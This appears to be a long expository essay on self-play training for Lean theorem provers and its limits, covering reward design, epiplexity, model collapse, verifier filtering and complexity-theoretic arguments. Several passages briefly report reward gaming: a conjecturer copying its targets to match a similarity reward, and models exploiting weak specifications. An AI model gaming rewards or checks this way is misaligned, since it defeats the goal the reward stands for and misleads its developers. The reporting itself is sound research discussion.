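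The guide raised the fitted limit by 1.6 points, not much more than the uncertainty in the fit. Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets appears to have mattered more, because when Bailey and colleagues stopped doing this and also removed the guide, self-play had no advantage over plain reinforcement learning.

The failure in the last row starts with the solver. Under the other learning rule, CISPO, the solver came to write nearly the same proof every time, so it solved a problem in either all of its attempts or none. The conjecturer got no reward in either case, so it had nothing to learn from. A shortage of useful problems can therefore result from how the solver learns.

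### Targets and held-out problems

The SGS solve rates are all for problems in the training set. That is the right measure if the goal is to prove a particular list of theorems, since the solver is never given a human proof and Lean checks every proof it writes. But Bailey and colleagues report no results on held-out problems, so it is unclear whether the solver has become better at mathematics in general.

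Dong and Ma did test STP on held-out problems. The table gives results with 3,200 attempts per problem on miniF2F's competition problems and ProofNet's undergraduate ones:

| Model | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP's starting model | 53.3% | 21.0% |
| The same model after its developers' reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 22.0% |
| STP, with self-play on LeanWorkbook only | 61.1% | 23.1% |
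| STP, with the benchmarks' practice problems added | 65.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play clearly helped with competition problems, but only slightly with undergraduate mathematics. STP also solved 8 of 644 problems on PutnamBench, where the previous best was 6. Some of the improvement came from proofs of LeanWorkbook's own problems. To measure how much the conjectures contributed, Dong and Ma retrained the starting model with and without them. Including them improved results on the two benchmarks by about 2–3%. The effect on new problems was therefore much smaller than the gain on the training targets.

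### Self-play with computer programs

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies self-play to short Python programs. The model might write a function that reverses a list and drops its first item, and choose the input [1, 2, 3]. Running the program gives the output, [2, 1]. As the solver, the same model may have to predict this output, find an input that produces it, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs.

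The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the system as using no human tasks. But "zero" refers only to tasks, because the underlying model has already learned from human text and code.

*CompassPlay* contains a useful test of how much the conjecturer's training contributes. Its experiments used Absolute Zero's method with a 7-billion-parameter coding model, and measured average accuracy on held-out coding and mathematics benchmarks:

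| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Solver only | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Solver and conjecturer, rewarded for difficulty | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| Solver and conjecturer, with CompassPlay's reward | 58.4% | 50.4% |

Most of the improvement came from training the solver on problems that the model wrote without being rewarded for writing good ones. Rewarding the model for writing difficult problems added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics, though the figures for training only the solver come from a single run.

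CompassPlay's reward estimates what a problem would teach. It compares the direction in which training on the new problem would move the solver's parameters, g, with the direction that would improve its answers to a set of reference problems, g_ref:

$$r=\cos(g,g_{\text{ref}})=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{ref}}\rVert}.$$

The reward is close to 1 when the two directions agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated. In the coding experiment, the reference set contained only 32 human-written mathematics problems with solutions, so a small amount of human data may be enough to steer a much larger amount of generated data.

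In Lean, the same idea unexpectedly led the conjecturer to copy its targets. The experiment used Bailey and colleagues' 3,323 targets, and the reference for each conjecture was the solver's proof of a target that the conjecturer could see, so the easiest way to match the reference was to copy the target. By round 75, 96% of the conjectures that qualified for a reward were near copies, many differing only in variable names. Multiplying the reward by a measure of novelty almost eliminated the copying. The solver then solved 2,031 targets in 150 rounds, compared with 2,010 under the difficulty reward. That difference means little with one run each, but the new method reached 2,010 with 40% less computing.

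*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the loop depends on filtering its problems. The filter admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. Accuracy at predicting outputs rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the filter, but fell below 1% without it, even when the solver's reward depended on the program's real output. Without the filter, the conjecturer increasingly wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on how the computer displays decimals.

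This ambiguity is much less of a danger in formal mathematics, because Lean's kernel always gives the same result for a given proof. A control experiment by Pu and colleagues supports this. In a tiny programming language where every valid program has exactly one output, removing the filter did not cause a collapse as long as the reward used the true answer.

Even with the filter, the solver stopped improving late in training, when under 1% of the conjecturer's problems were both valid and suitably difficult. *SPADE* (2026) describes a similar plateau after a few rounds in R-Zero, another self-play system that starts without human tasks.

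### When the number of provable theorems grows exponentially

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, work out conditions under which self-play would not stall. They represent theorems as points in a graph and draw lines between theorems that are about equally hard for every prover of a given kind. They make five assumptions:

1. The prover starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs are known.
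2. If it trains on enough proved theorems of some kind, its solve rate will be at least p on all but a small share ε of theorems of that kind.
3. Solve rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. The conjecturer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
5. The graph is infinite and well connected, so that a substantial share of the lines from any finite group of theorems leads outside the group.

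In each round, the conjecturer moves from known theorems to randomly chosen neighbours. If the prover's solve rate on a known theorem is p, its solve rate on a neighbour is at least p/2. For p = 1/2, the prover needs at most four attempts on average to prove the neighbour. It then trains on the new proofs, which restores its solve rate to p, and the next round starts from there. The assumptions therefore guarantee the intermediate problems that were assumed to exist in the six-step example.

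Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle after t rounds is, with high probability, at least

$$N_t\ \ge\ c\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\frac{1}{2\kappa^2}}\right)^{2t},$$

where c is a constant and κ measures connectivity, with smaller values for better-connected graphs. The number grows exponentially if ε is less than 1/(2κ²).

For example, suppose every theorem has three neighbours and the lines never form a loop, so the graph branches like a tree. At least a third of the lines from any finite group of theorems then lead outside it, which gives κ = 3. If training fails on 1% of theorems, the formula guarantees that the number of provable theorems grows by about 10% a round, doubling roughly every seven rounds.

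One of Chen and Li's examples shows why connectivity matters, although they use it only to illustrate neighbours and it does not meet their connectivity assumption. It concerns powers in a finite cyclic group, such as the remainders that powers of 2 leave when divided by 23. Since 2⁵ = 32 leaves a remainder of 9, the exponent 5 proves the theorem that some power of 2 leaves a remainder of 9. Doubling gives a neighbouring theorem, that some power leaves a remainder of 18, which the exponent 6 proves. Each theorem is an easy step from the last, but there are only 11, and they form a ring. Moving around a ring of any size reaches at most two new theorems a round, so growth is slow and eventually stops.

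### Why more theorems need not mean more mathematics

A prover could prove exponentially many theorems that are all minor variations on simple arithmetic. Chen and Li therefore also measure how diverse these theorems are, by counting the other theorems within a few steps of them. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one's all come from a single cluster and the other's are split evenly between two, the second prover will usually have more theorems within a few steps.

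Random steps don't achieve such a spread well. Suppose theorems come in clusters of 1,000, and each theorem is a neighbour of all the others in its cluster and of one theorem in each of three other clusters. A random step then leaves the cluster only 0.3% of the time. Chen and Li design a conjecturer that looks ahead and favours neighbours that lead to different parts of the graph. In this example, it would leave the cluster on about 75% of steps. They prove the advantage only for very regular graphs of this kind.

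The SGS results fit this distinction between number and diversity. When the conjecturer was not given the targets, it still produced many new provable problems, but they did not help the solver prove more targets. The SGS curve levelled off, which is consistent with Chen and Li's theorem because a solver could keep proving new theorems indefinitely without proving the remaining targets.

### How realistic the assumptions are

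The assumption about starting data is easy to meet, because Mathlib and the provers' earlier successes supply proved theorems.

The similarity and connectivity assumptions are in tension. Drawing lines only between almost identical theorems can always satisfy similarity, but the graph may then break up into separate clusters. Small changes can matter a lot to real provers, as Taylor and colleagues' experiment with unfamiliar definitions showed. Trivial variations could make the graph well connected, but then the theorem would hold while having little bearing on mathematical progress.

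Access to neighbours is also an idealisation, because a real conjecturer has to guess. At the start of SGS, the conjecturer produced a usable statement only about half the time. New mathematics also comes from combining results, as when "A implies B" and "B implies C" give "A implies C". Chen and Li acknowledge that their conjecturer, which starts from one theorem at a time, does not easily capture this.

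The assumption about training matters most for whether data or models are the constraint. Under it, a given kind of prover can always learn the proofs the loop produces, however many rounds have passed, so a network of fixed size never runs out of capacity. Chen and Li's theorem thus describes how a prover could escape a shortage of data, but it assumes that the model is not the constraint. Dong and Ma were more immediately worried that their model would forget earlier skills, so they periodically retrained it from its starting point on all the proofs it had found.

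## Whether a closed loop can add information

Under Chen and Li's assumptions, a prover could go on proving new theorems forever without new human data. An objection from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, is that these theorems would teach it nothing. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's synthetic data are the output of a computation on the model and the data it already had.
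2. Computation cannot increase information.
3. Training on synthetic data therefore cannot teach a model anything new.

A model's output is normally just the result of a computation, even though the model picks its tokens partly at random. The randomness usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this makes the whole process deterministic. The claim that computation cannot increase information rests on two correct theorems.

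### Two theorems about computation

The data processing inequality concerns something we want to know, W, the data we have about it, X, and anything we compute from those data, Y:

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W).$$

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Suppose a witness remembers the first three digits of a six-digit number plate. Those digits provide about 10 bits of information about the plate, because they single out one of 1,000 possible beginnings. The police can copy, sort or multiply them, but no calculation on them will reveal the other three digits.

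The other theorem measures the information in a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A million zeros have a low complexity because a very short program prints them. A million coin flips almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than list them. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

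$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c.$$

Joining the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f gives a program that prints f(x), and c is the fixed length of the code that joins them.

By this measure, oddly, anyone who has the axioms and the checker has almost nothing left to learn from proofs. A short program could go through every string of up to a million symbols, run Lean on each one, and print the valid proofs. It would take impractically long, but it would eventually print every proof up to that length, including those no one has found. The complexity of the whole collection is therefore little more than the size of Lean.

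AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, makes that conclusion hard to accept. It learned chess by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the trained network must be low. Yet the network plays better than any person, and Finzi and colleagues note that its knowledge of openings, tactics and the values of pieces takes up megabytes.

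### An observer with limited computing power

Finzi and colleagues trace the problem to both theorems' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so such an observer would learn nothing from AlphaZero's games, though a person or a neural network would learn a lot. Similarly, 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but if a product is hundreds of digits long, its factors are new information to anyone who lacks the computing power to find them.

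They therefore define information relative to an observer who can run a program for at most T steps. The observer looks for a program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data, and tries to keep the total length of the program and the encoded data as short as possible:

$$P^{*}=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^{*}|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P^{*}(X)}\big].$$

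Here |P| is the program's length in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data once the observer has the program. The length of the best program, S_T, is the epiplexity, the amount of structure the observer can learn from the data. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

A million alternating zeros and ones have almost no epiplexity or time-bounded entropy, since a tiny program predicts them perfectly. A million coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a million bits of time-bounded entropy. Most useful data lie in between. If the best program the observer can run within its time limit is 50,000 bits long, and using it reduces a million bits of data to 600,000, then the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000.

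For an observer of this kind, computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues prove this for a secure pseudorandom generator G that stretches a random seed U_k of k bits into n bits. The observer's running time may grow only as a fixed power of the length of the data, such as n² or n³. If ΔH is the amount by which the output's time-bounded entropy exceeds the seed's, then

$$\Delta H>(n-k)-c-n\,\varepsilon(k),$$

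where c is a constant and ε measures how well any such observer can tell the output from true randomness, which is negligibly small for a secure generator. If a 256-bit seed yields a million bits, the output has at most 256 bits of entropy in the ordinary sense, but this observer finds nearly all of the million bits unpredictable. The theorem assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

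However, a pseudorandom generator only creates noise. Finzi and colleagues also prove that its output has almost no epiplexity, so there is almost nothing in it to learn. They prove much less about learnable structure. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, then there are data sources whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, which is very slow. They think a short program can probably generate data with far more epiplexity than its own length, but their evidence for this is experimental.

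### Learnable structure from simple rules

One of these experiments used cellular automata. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all change at once according to a fixed rule. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, so there are just 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the initial one. They used 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules:

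| Rule | New value of a cell | Progress in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's value | Soon predicted the row perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, reversed if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | None | Low | Very high |
| 54 | Its own value, reversed if either neighbour is 1 | Slow but continuing | High | Medium |

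Over an even number of steps, Rule 15 only moves the row sideways, because its reversals of the cells cancel out. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the models could not predict the result. Rule 54 produces patterns that travel along the row and collide, and the models could learn their behavior. The three programs are almost the same length and use the same amount of computation, so neither length nor computation determines how much a model can learn from the output.

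Finzi and colleagues conclude that anyone generating synthetic data should avoid computations that are easy to reverse. Finding proofs fits this advice, since reading the statement off a proof is trivial but finding a proof from the statement is often very hard. Alchemy's substitutions in Mathlib theorems are much easier to undo, which may be one reason training on millions of them improved a prover so little. But being hard to reverse is not enough, as rule 30 shows.

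These epiplexity values are estimates, because no one can search through all possible programs. The simpler of two methods measures a network's error on each new batch of data before training on it, then adds up the differences between these errors and the finished network's error. If a network averages 3.5 bits of error per token over a million tokens and ends at 3.0, its estimated epiplexity is 500,000 bits. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is a heuristic. Their more rigorous method, in which one network learns from another's output, usually gives values several times smaller but mostly ranks datasets in the same order.

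The amount a dataset can teach also depends on the model. In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues included a network that could work through the intermediate rows. Given enough computing power, this network abruptly switched to simulating the rule exactly. Exact simulation takes only a short program, so the measured epiplexity dropped. Networks with less computing power had to learn the travelling patterns instead. It therefore makes little sense to ask how informative a set of synthetic proofs is without specifying the model.

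High epiplexity does not guarantee that data will help with a particular task. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and the other with the final position first. Putting the position first gave higher epiplexity, probably because the model had to infer how the game had reached it. After further training on two new tasks, the models were equally good at solving chess puzzles, but the one trained with the position first was clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Similarly, a prover could learn a great deal from a million theorems about one obscure structure without improving at anything else.

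### When models train on their own mistakes

A model that trains on its own output may also learn its own errors. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each generation of a model trains on text from the one before. They found that rare kinds of text disappear first, and that later generations may produce a narrow range of output that barely resembles the original data. They called this model collapse.

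Rare events disappear because every sample is finite. Suppose one proof in 1,000 uses a certain technique, and each generation learns only from 1,000 proofs by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of those proofs uses the technique. If so, it will be missing from the training data of the new model and every later generation. Shumailov and colleagues also proved a version of this for bell curves. If each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last one, the spread shrinks to zero, while the expected distance from the original data grows without limit.

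In their language experiment, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, which improved its perplexity from 115 to 34. They then trained successive generations on text written by their predecessors. By the fifth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

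Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that such experiments are unrealistic because each generation's data replace the previous data. In practice, old text stays available when new text appears. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, then on stories the models wrote. Each generation got worse at predicting the original kind of story when new stories replaced the old ones, but performance stayed the same or improved when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

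They also worked out the effect for a simple statistical model that fits a straight-line relationship. Relative to the first model, the error after n generations is

$$\underbrace{n}_{\text{replace}}\qquad\text{or at most}\qquad \underbrace{1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots+\tfrac1{n^2}}_{\text{accumulate}}<1.65 .$$

After 100 generations, replacing the data each time multiplies the error by 100, while accumulating it multiplies the error by less than 1.65. A larger dataset alone does not explain the difference, because the error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically, when each generation trains on an ever larger set of purely synthetic data.

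Accumulation limits the damage, but synthetic data do not necessarily improve the model. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. To improve on the original data, a loop needs some way to tell good output from bad.

### What filtering changes

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) added a filter to the same kind of statistical model. The filter has its own estimate of the truth, which may be wrong, and accepts a synthetic example if it is close enough to what that estimate predicts. They proved that if the number of accepted examples keeps growing, repeated training moves the model towards the filter's estimate. The model therefore approaches the truth if the estimate is correct, but if the estimate is slightly wrong, the model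 may improve for a while and then level off or get worse.

Something similar happened with images of handwritten digits. An image generator trained on 500 real images improved over 40 rounds of training on its own output when a second network selected the best 10%. Its final score was 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without this selection, the images got much worse. But the second network had itself trained on the 60,000 images, so part of the improvement came from real data that the generator had never seen.

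Lean's kernel needs no such training data and has no comparable bias about whether a proof is valid. But a specification can be biased, and Tan's models learned to exploit weak ones, as one would expect from Yi and colleagues' theorem.

Even a perfect filter can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) considers a filter that compares each example with the true answer and accepts it if the error is below a threshold. If the threshold is small compared with the random variation in the model's output, and enough examples pass, each round of training removes a fixed fraction of the original error. But fewer examples pass at a lower threshold. When training updates only some of the model's parameters, lowering the threshold can first reduce the error and then increase it.

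Sheen and Zhou also found that some randomness in the output helps. With too little randomness, the filter mostly accepts examples the model already gets right. The same happens when a prover trains on all its accepted proofs, most of which may be of easy statements. AlphaProof and SGS avoid this by favouring problems they solve only sometimes.

### Zenil's theorem and the role of the checker

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, presents model collapse as a limit on AI that improves itself without outside help. In Zenil's notation, P is the true distribution of data, Q_t is the distribution that the model produces in round t, and the next model trains on the mixture

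$$P'_t=\alpha_t P+(1-\alpha_t)Q_t .$$

The number α_t is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. Under Zenil's theorems, if α_t falls to zero over time, the model's output will lose variety and drift from the truth. If α_t stays constant and positive, and the model can represent any distribution perfectly, the model converges to P. With an outside share of 10%, for example, the weight of the original model falls below 1% after 44 rounds.

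Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on what counts as coming from outside. Zenil includes any signal whose correctness does not depend on the model's current distribution, and gives "outputs validated by an external verifier" as an example. If a prover trains only on proofs that Lean has accepted, its outside share is 100%, even if it wrote them all itself. Zenil excludes systems with fixed axioms and an unchanging verifier from the collapse result, and discusses AlphaZero as a case where a perfect verifier exists. The theorem is a warning about open-ended text, where the judge is often another fallible model.

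This exclusion does not prove that a loop with a checker will improve. Zenil's convergence result assumes that the outside signal consists of fresh samples from the true distribution P, whereas accepted proofs are samples of what the model happened to find.

However, the checker changes how the data processing inequality applies. Without a checker, the next model depends only on the current one, so it cannot contain more information about which proofs are valid. With a checker, it also depends on the verdicts, which can supply that information. Adding a checker is a weaker answer to the argument from Kolmogorov complexity, because Lean is itself a fairly short program and adds little to the total complexity. The answer to that argument has to be Finzi and colleagues' point that the verdicts are predictable in principle, but the model lacks the computing power to work them all out in advance.

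A checker also doesn't keep proofs varied. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when any valid answer earns 1 and any other earns 0, a model that always writes the same proof of a theorem gets full marks, even if many other proofs exist. Shumailov and colleagues' reasoning about rare events therefore still applies to correct proofs. The SGS solver had this problem under one learning rule. It helps to keep old proofs in the training set, as AlphaProof did with its human ones.

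### How much a verdict tells the model

A final verdict answers a single yes-or-no question, so it cannot convey more than one bit on average. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

$$h(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}.$$

| Chance of success | Bits if the proof passes | Bits if it fails | Average bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
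| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.000021 | 47,000 |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, a failure gives the model almost no information because it was nearly certain. A success provides about 10 bits, enough to identify one attempt among 1,000. The average is 0.011 bits per attempt.

The verdicts on ten million attempts at this success rate contain only about 114,000 bits, or 14 kilobytes. The 5 million tokens of tactics in AlphaProof's Mathlib examples would provide 44 times as much information even at one bit per token. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 had about 3 bits of storage capacity per token of its training text. By contrast, a million-token attempt that ends in one verdict provides at most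 one bit.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning works as well as it does because the few bits it provides are unusually valuable. Imitating a text teaches a model to predict every token, including many that have no effect on whether the answer is right, while a verdict concerns only success. This could explain why large gains sometimes appear within as few as ten training updates.

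The essay adds that a small amount of information can produce large gains only in a model that is already close to succeeding. A pretrained language model has learned most of what it needs from text. AlphaZero had to learn everything from the outcomes of games, so it needed an enormous number of them. The essay also suggests that larger networks did little for older systems that learned from scratch because the outcomes supplied too little information to fill the extra capacity. A prover that learned from scratch would likewise be limited by the supply of informative verdicts, not the size of its network.

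A better pretrained prover also increases that supply. If its success rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the same number of attempts yields about 41 times as much information. Easier problems have the same effect, which also helps explain why intermediate problems help a solver that keeps failing at its targets.

Lean also gives a prover feedback on every tactic, not just a final verdict. This feedback is new information for a real model, although an observer with unlimited computing power could in principle predict all of it. A working proof that took thousands of attempts to find is also new information for the model.

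### What a checker cannot supply

Lean checks proofs relative to a set of axioms but cannot check whether a new axiom is true. If a user declares a false axiom, Lean will accept proofs that depend on it. Yet some truths cannot be proved without new axioms. Finzi and colleagues cite Gregory Chaitin's theorem that for any formal system there is a number L, often no more than a few thousand, such that the system cannot prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L.

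Nearly all long strings have a complexity above L. If you flip a coin a million times, there is less than a one in a million chance that a program more than 20 bits shorter than the result can print it. So you can be practically certain that the result's complexity is far above L, but a loop that keeps the same axioms will never prove it, however much computing power it has. Mathematicians rarely run into this limit in ordinary work, so it is unlikely to be what limits provers now.

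Definitions matter more in practice than in principle. A definition abbreviates something the language can already express, so an observer with unlimited computing power would not need it. But the right definition can make a proof short enough for a real prover to find. Minimo could not introduce definitions. Other models can propose them, but Lean accepts useless definitions as well as good ones.

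The checker also does not measure importance, so a conjecturer can earn rewards for convoluted problems that nobody would want to solve. The program that prints every valid proof would print all of Mathlib's, along with an astronomical number of trivial ones. People chose Mathlib's theorems because they thought them worth proving. The axioms do not determine that choice, so a loop has to get information about which theorems matter from a source other than the axioms and the checker.

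A closed loop may need only a little outside information, as the written instructions for SGS's guide and CompassPlay's 32 reference problems suggest. But both systems started from models already trained on large amounts of human text and code, which included some information about which problems people care about.

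## Whether the difficulty of finding proofs sets a limit

A prover does not have time to check every possible proof, and an objection from complexity theory holds that learning cannot make up for this:

1. Finding proofs is a hard problem, in a technical sense.
2. No algorithm can solve a hard problem efficiently, except in small cases.
3. A trained model is an algorithm.
4. Therefore neither more data nor a better model will take a prover far beyond small cases.

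If the argument is sound, neither data nor models will be the binding constraint for long, because increasing either will soon stop helping.

### P, NP and the length of proofs

In complexity theory, a problem is an infinite family of questions, such as "Is N prime?" for every whole number N. P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning a question n symbols long takes at most about nᵏ steps, for some fixed k. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.

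The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose your boss at Meta asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. If someone hands you a list of 300 names, you can check it by looking up 44,850 pairs. But there are far too many groups of 300 to try them all, and nobody knows a significantly faster way to find a group who are all friends.

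A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Finding a group of a given size in which everyone is friends with everyone else is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it.

Now fix a set of axioms and ask whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. If the time allowed grows with n as well as with the length of the statement, this problem is in NP, because the proof is its own certificate. (A short Lean proof can set off a long calculation, so in Lean the limit has to cover the kernel's steps too.)

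The problem is also NP-hard. To see why, consider satisfiability, or SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. One such formula is

$$(x\text{ or }y)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not }x\text{ or }z)\ \text{ and }\ (\text{not }y\text{ or not }z).$$

A program can easily turn this into the mathematical statement that suitable values of x, y and z exist. If they do, a short proof gives the values (here x and z are true and y is false) and checks each of the three clauses. If they don't, the statement is false and cannot be proved from sound axioms. So an algorithm that quickly found every short proof would also quickly solve SAT and every other problem in NP. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow recalls an old joke that anyone who proved P = NP would win all seven $1 million Millennium Prizes, by using the result to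 find the other six proofs.

Without a limit on the length of the proof, the problem of deciding whether a statement has a proof is undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer for every statement. This follows from Alan Turing's theorem that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. (If one could, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.) The statement that a program stops is provable if the program does stop, because a record of its run is a proof, and unprovable if it doesn't, because sound axioms cannot prove a false statement. An algorithm that decided provability would therefore also decide which programs stop.

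Undecidability also implies that even the shortest proofs of some theorems are far longer than the theorems themselves. Suppose you could calculate, from the length of a provable statement, an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. You could then decide whether any statement is provable by checking every string up to that limit, which contradicts undecidability. So for any function f that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, there is a theorem of some length m with no proof shorter than f(m).

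### Dean and Naibo's argument

The philosophers Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, use these results to argue that AI will not make open mathematical questions much easier to settle. They have three premises:

1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics, and the complexity of deciding which statements the axioms prove is an accurate measure of how difficult it is.
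2. For the axioms that mathematicians use, that complexity is high.
3. If a problem has high complexity, no computer that people can build and use will be able to decide arbitrary cases of it.

The second premise is a theorem, and it holds even in some subjects where provability is decidable. Dean and Naibo, in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, cite Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin's work on statements about whole numbers that involve addition but not multiplication. An algorithm can settle every such statement, but Fischer and Rabin proved that the time required grows faster than exponentially in the worst case. Rabin concluded in 1974 that even short statements would often have impractically long proofs.

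The third premise is also reasonable if it is about arbitrary cases. But mathematicians do not work on arbitrary statements, so the argument depends on the first premise. A problem can be hard in general and still have a large easy part. SAT is NP-complete, for example, but a fast algorithm exists for formulas with only two terms in each clause, like the one above. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the questions mathematicians choose to study may be easier or harder than typical statements.

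Their defence was that AI's record so far gave no reason to think them easier. In the 2025 summary, they observed that automated methods had not settled any question that mathematicians considered significant. The successes had come mostly from brute force, a search through candidates that makes little use of the mathematical content. The successes had also been limited to statements of the form "there is an n with property φ", where φ is easy to check. One can confirm such a statement by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on. Most famous conjectures are instead that every n has some property, which no number of examples can confirm.

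Events in 2026 have made this defence out of date. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November. Dean and Naibo had given the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a significant open question. It is equivalent to a statement about every whole number, so it lacks the simple form to which they thought automation was limited.

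The limitation never applied to systems that search for proofs. Checking examples cannot confirm that every n has property φ, but finding a proof can. Dean and Naibo recognized this and conceded that nothing in principle ruled out an automated proof of a Millennium problem, though they expected any such proof to look like brute force.

The Riemann proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, about nine times the size of Mathlib, but length is not the same as brute force. Another result from 2026 clearly didn't rely on brute force. It concerns how many colours are needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey used a network of 1,581 points to show that four are not enough. When OpenAI announced that five are not enough either, Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*,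 at first assumed that its model had searched for a larger network. Instead, the model had proved that any colouring with five colours would yield one with a certain regularity, and that no such regular colouring exists.

So Dean and Naibo's conclusion still holds for arbitrary statements, but it was a poor guide to the questions that mathematicians care about.

### Does hardness confine any intelligence?

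Keith Adams, of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues more broadly in the 2025 essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that "intelligence" is too vague to support theorems about what AI can do, whereas "hardness" has an exact meaning that applies to every possible solver. Cryptographers protect messages by making attackers solve hard problems, and Adams proposes confining AI systems in the same way. Adams expects AI to run into hard problems everywhere, as people do, even without such barriers.

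*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, breaks this kind of argument into steps and disputes each one. The steps are that the tasks that matter are hard, that hard tasks are solvable only at small sizes, that the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals, and that the rewards for doing so are small and stay small. Gwern wrote the replies with AI's effect on the world in mind, and some fit mathematics better than others.

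An NP-hardness proof shows that, if P ≠ NP, any fast algorithm would fail on some inputs, but these may not be among the inputs people have. Gwern cites a planning program that solved a SAT formula with 1.12 million variables and 108 million clauses. Fortnow, in *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026), agrees that people now rarely meet an unsolvable case unless they look for one.

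This reply applies fully to mathematics. Fischer and Rabin also proved a steep lower bound for a theory of the real numbers that can express Euclidean geometry, yet HAGeo solved most of the Olympiad geometry problems it was tested on without a neural network.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. It is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. Proofs can't be approximate in this way, since Lean rejects a thousand-step proof if one step is wrong. A prover can settle for a weaker theorem, but the proof of that theorem must still be exact. For example, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which places certain zeros exactly on a line, it had proved that they lie within 3/8 of that line.

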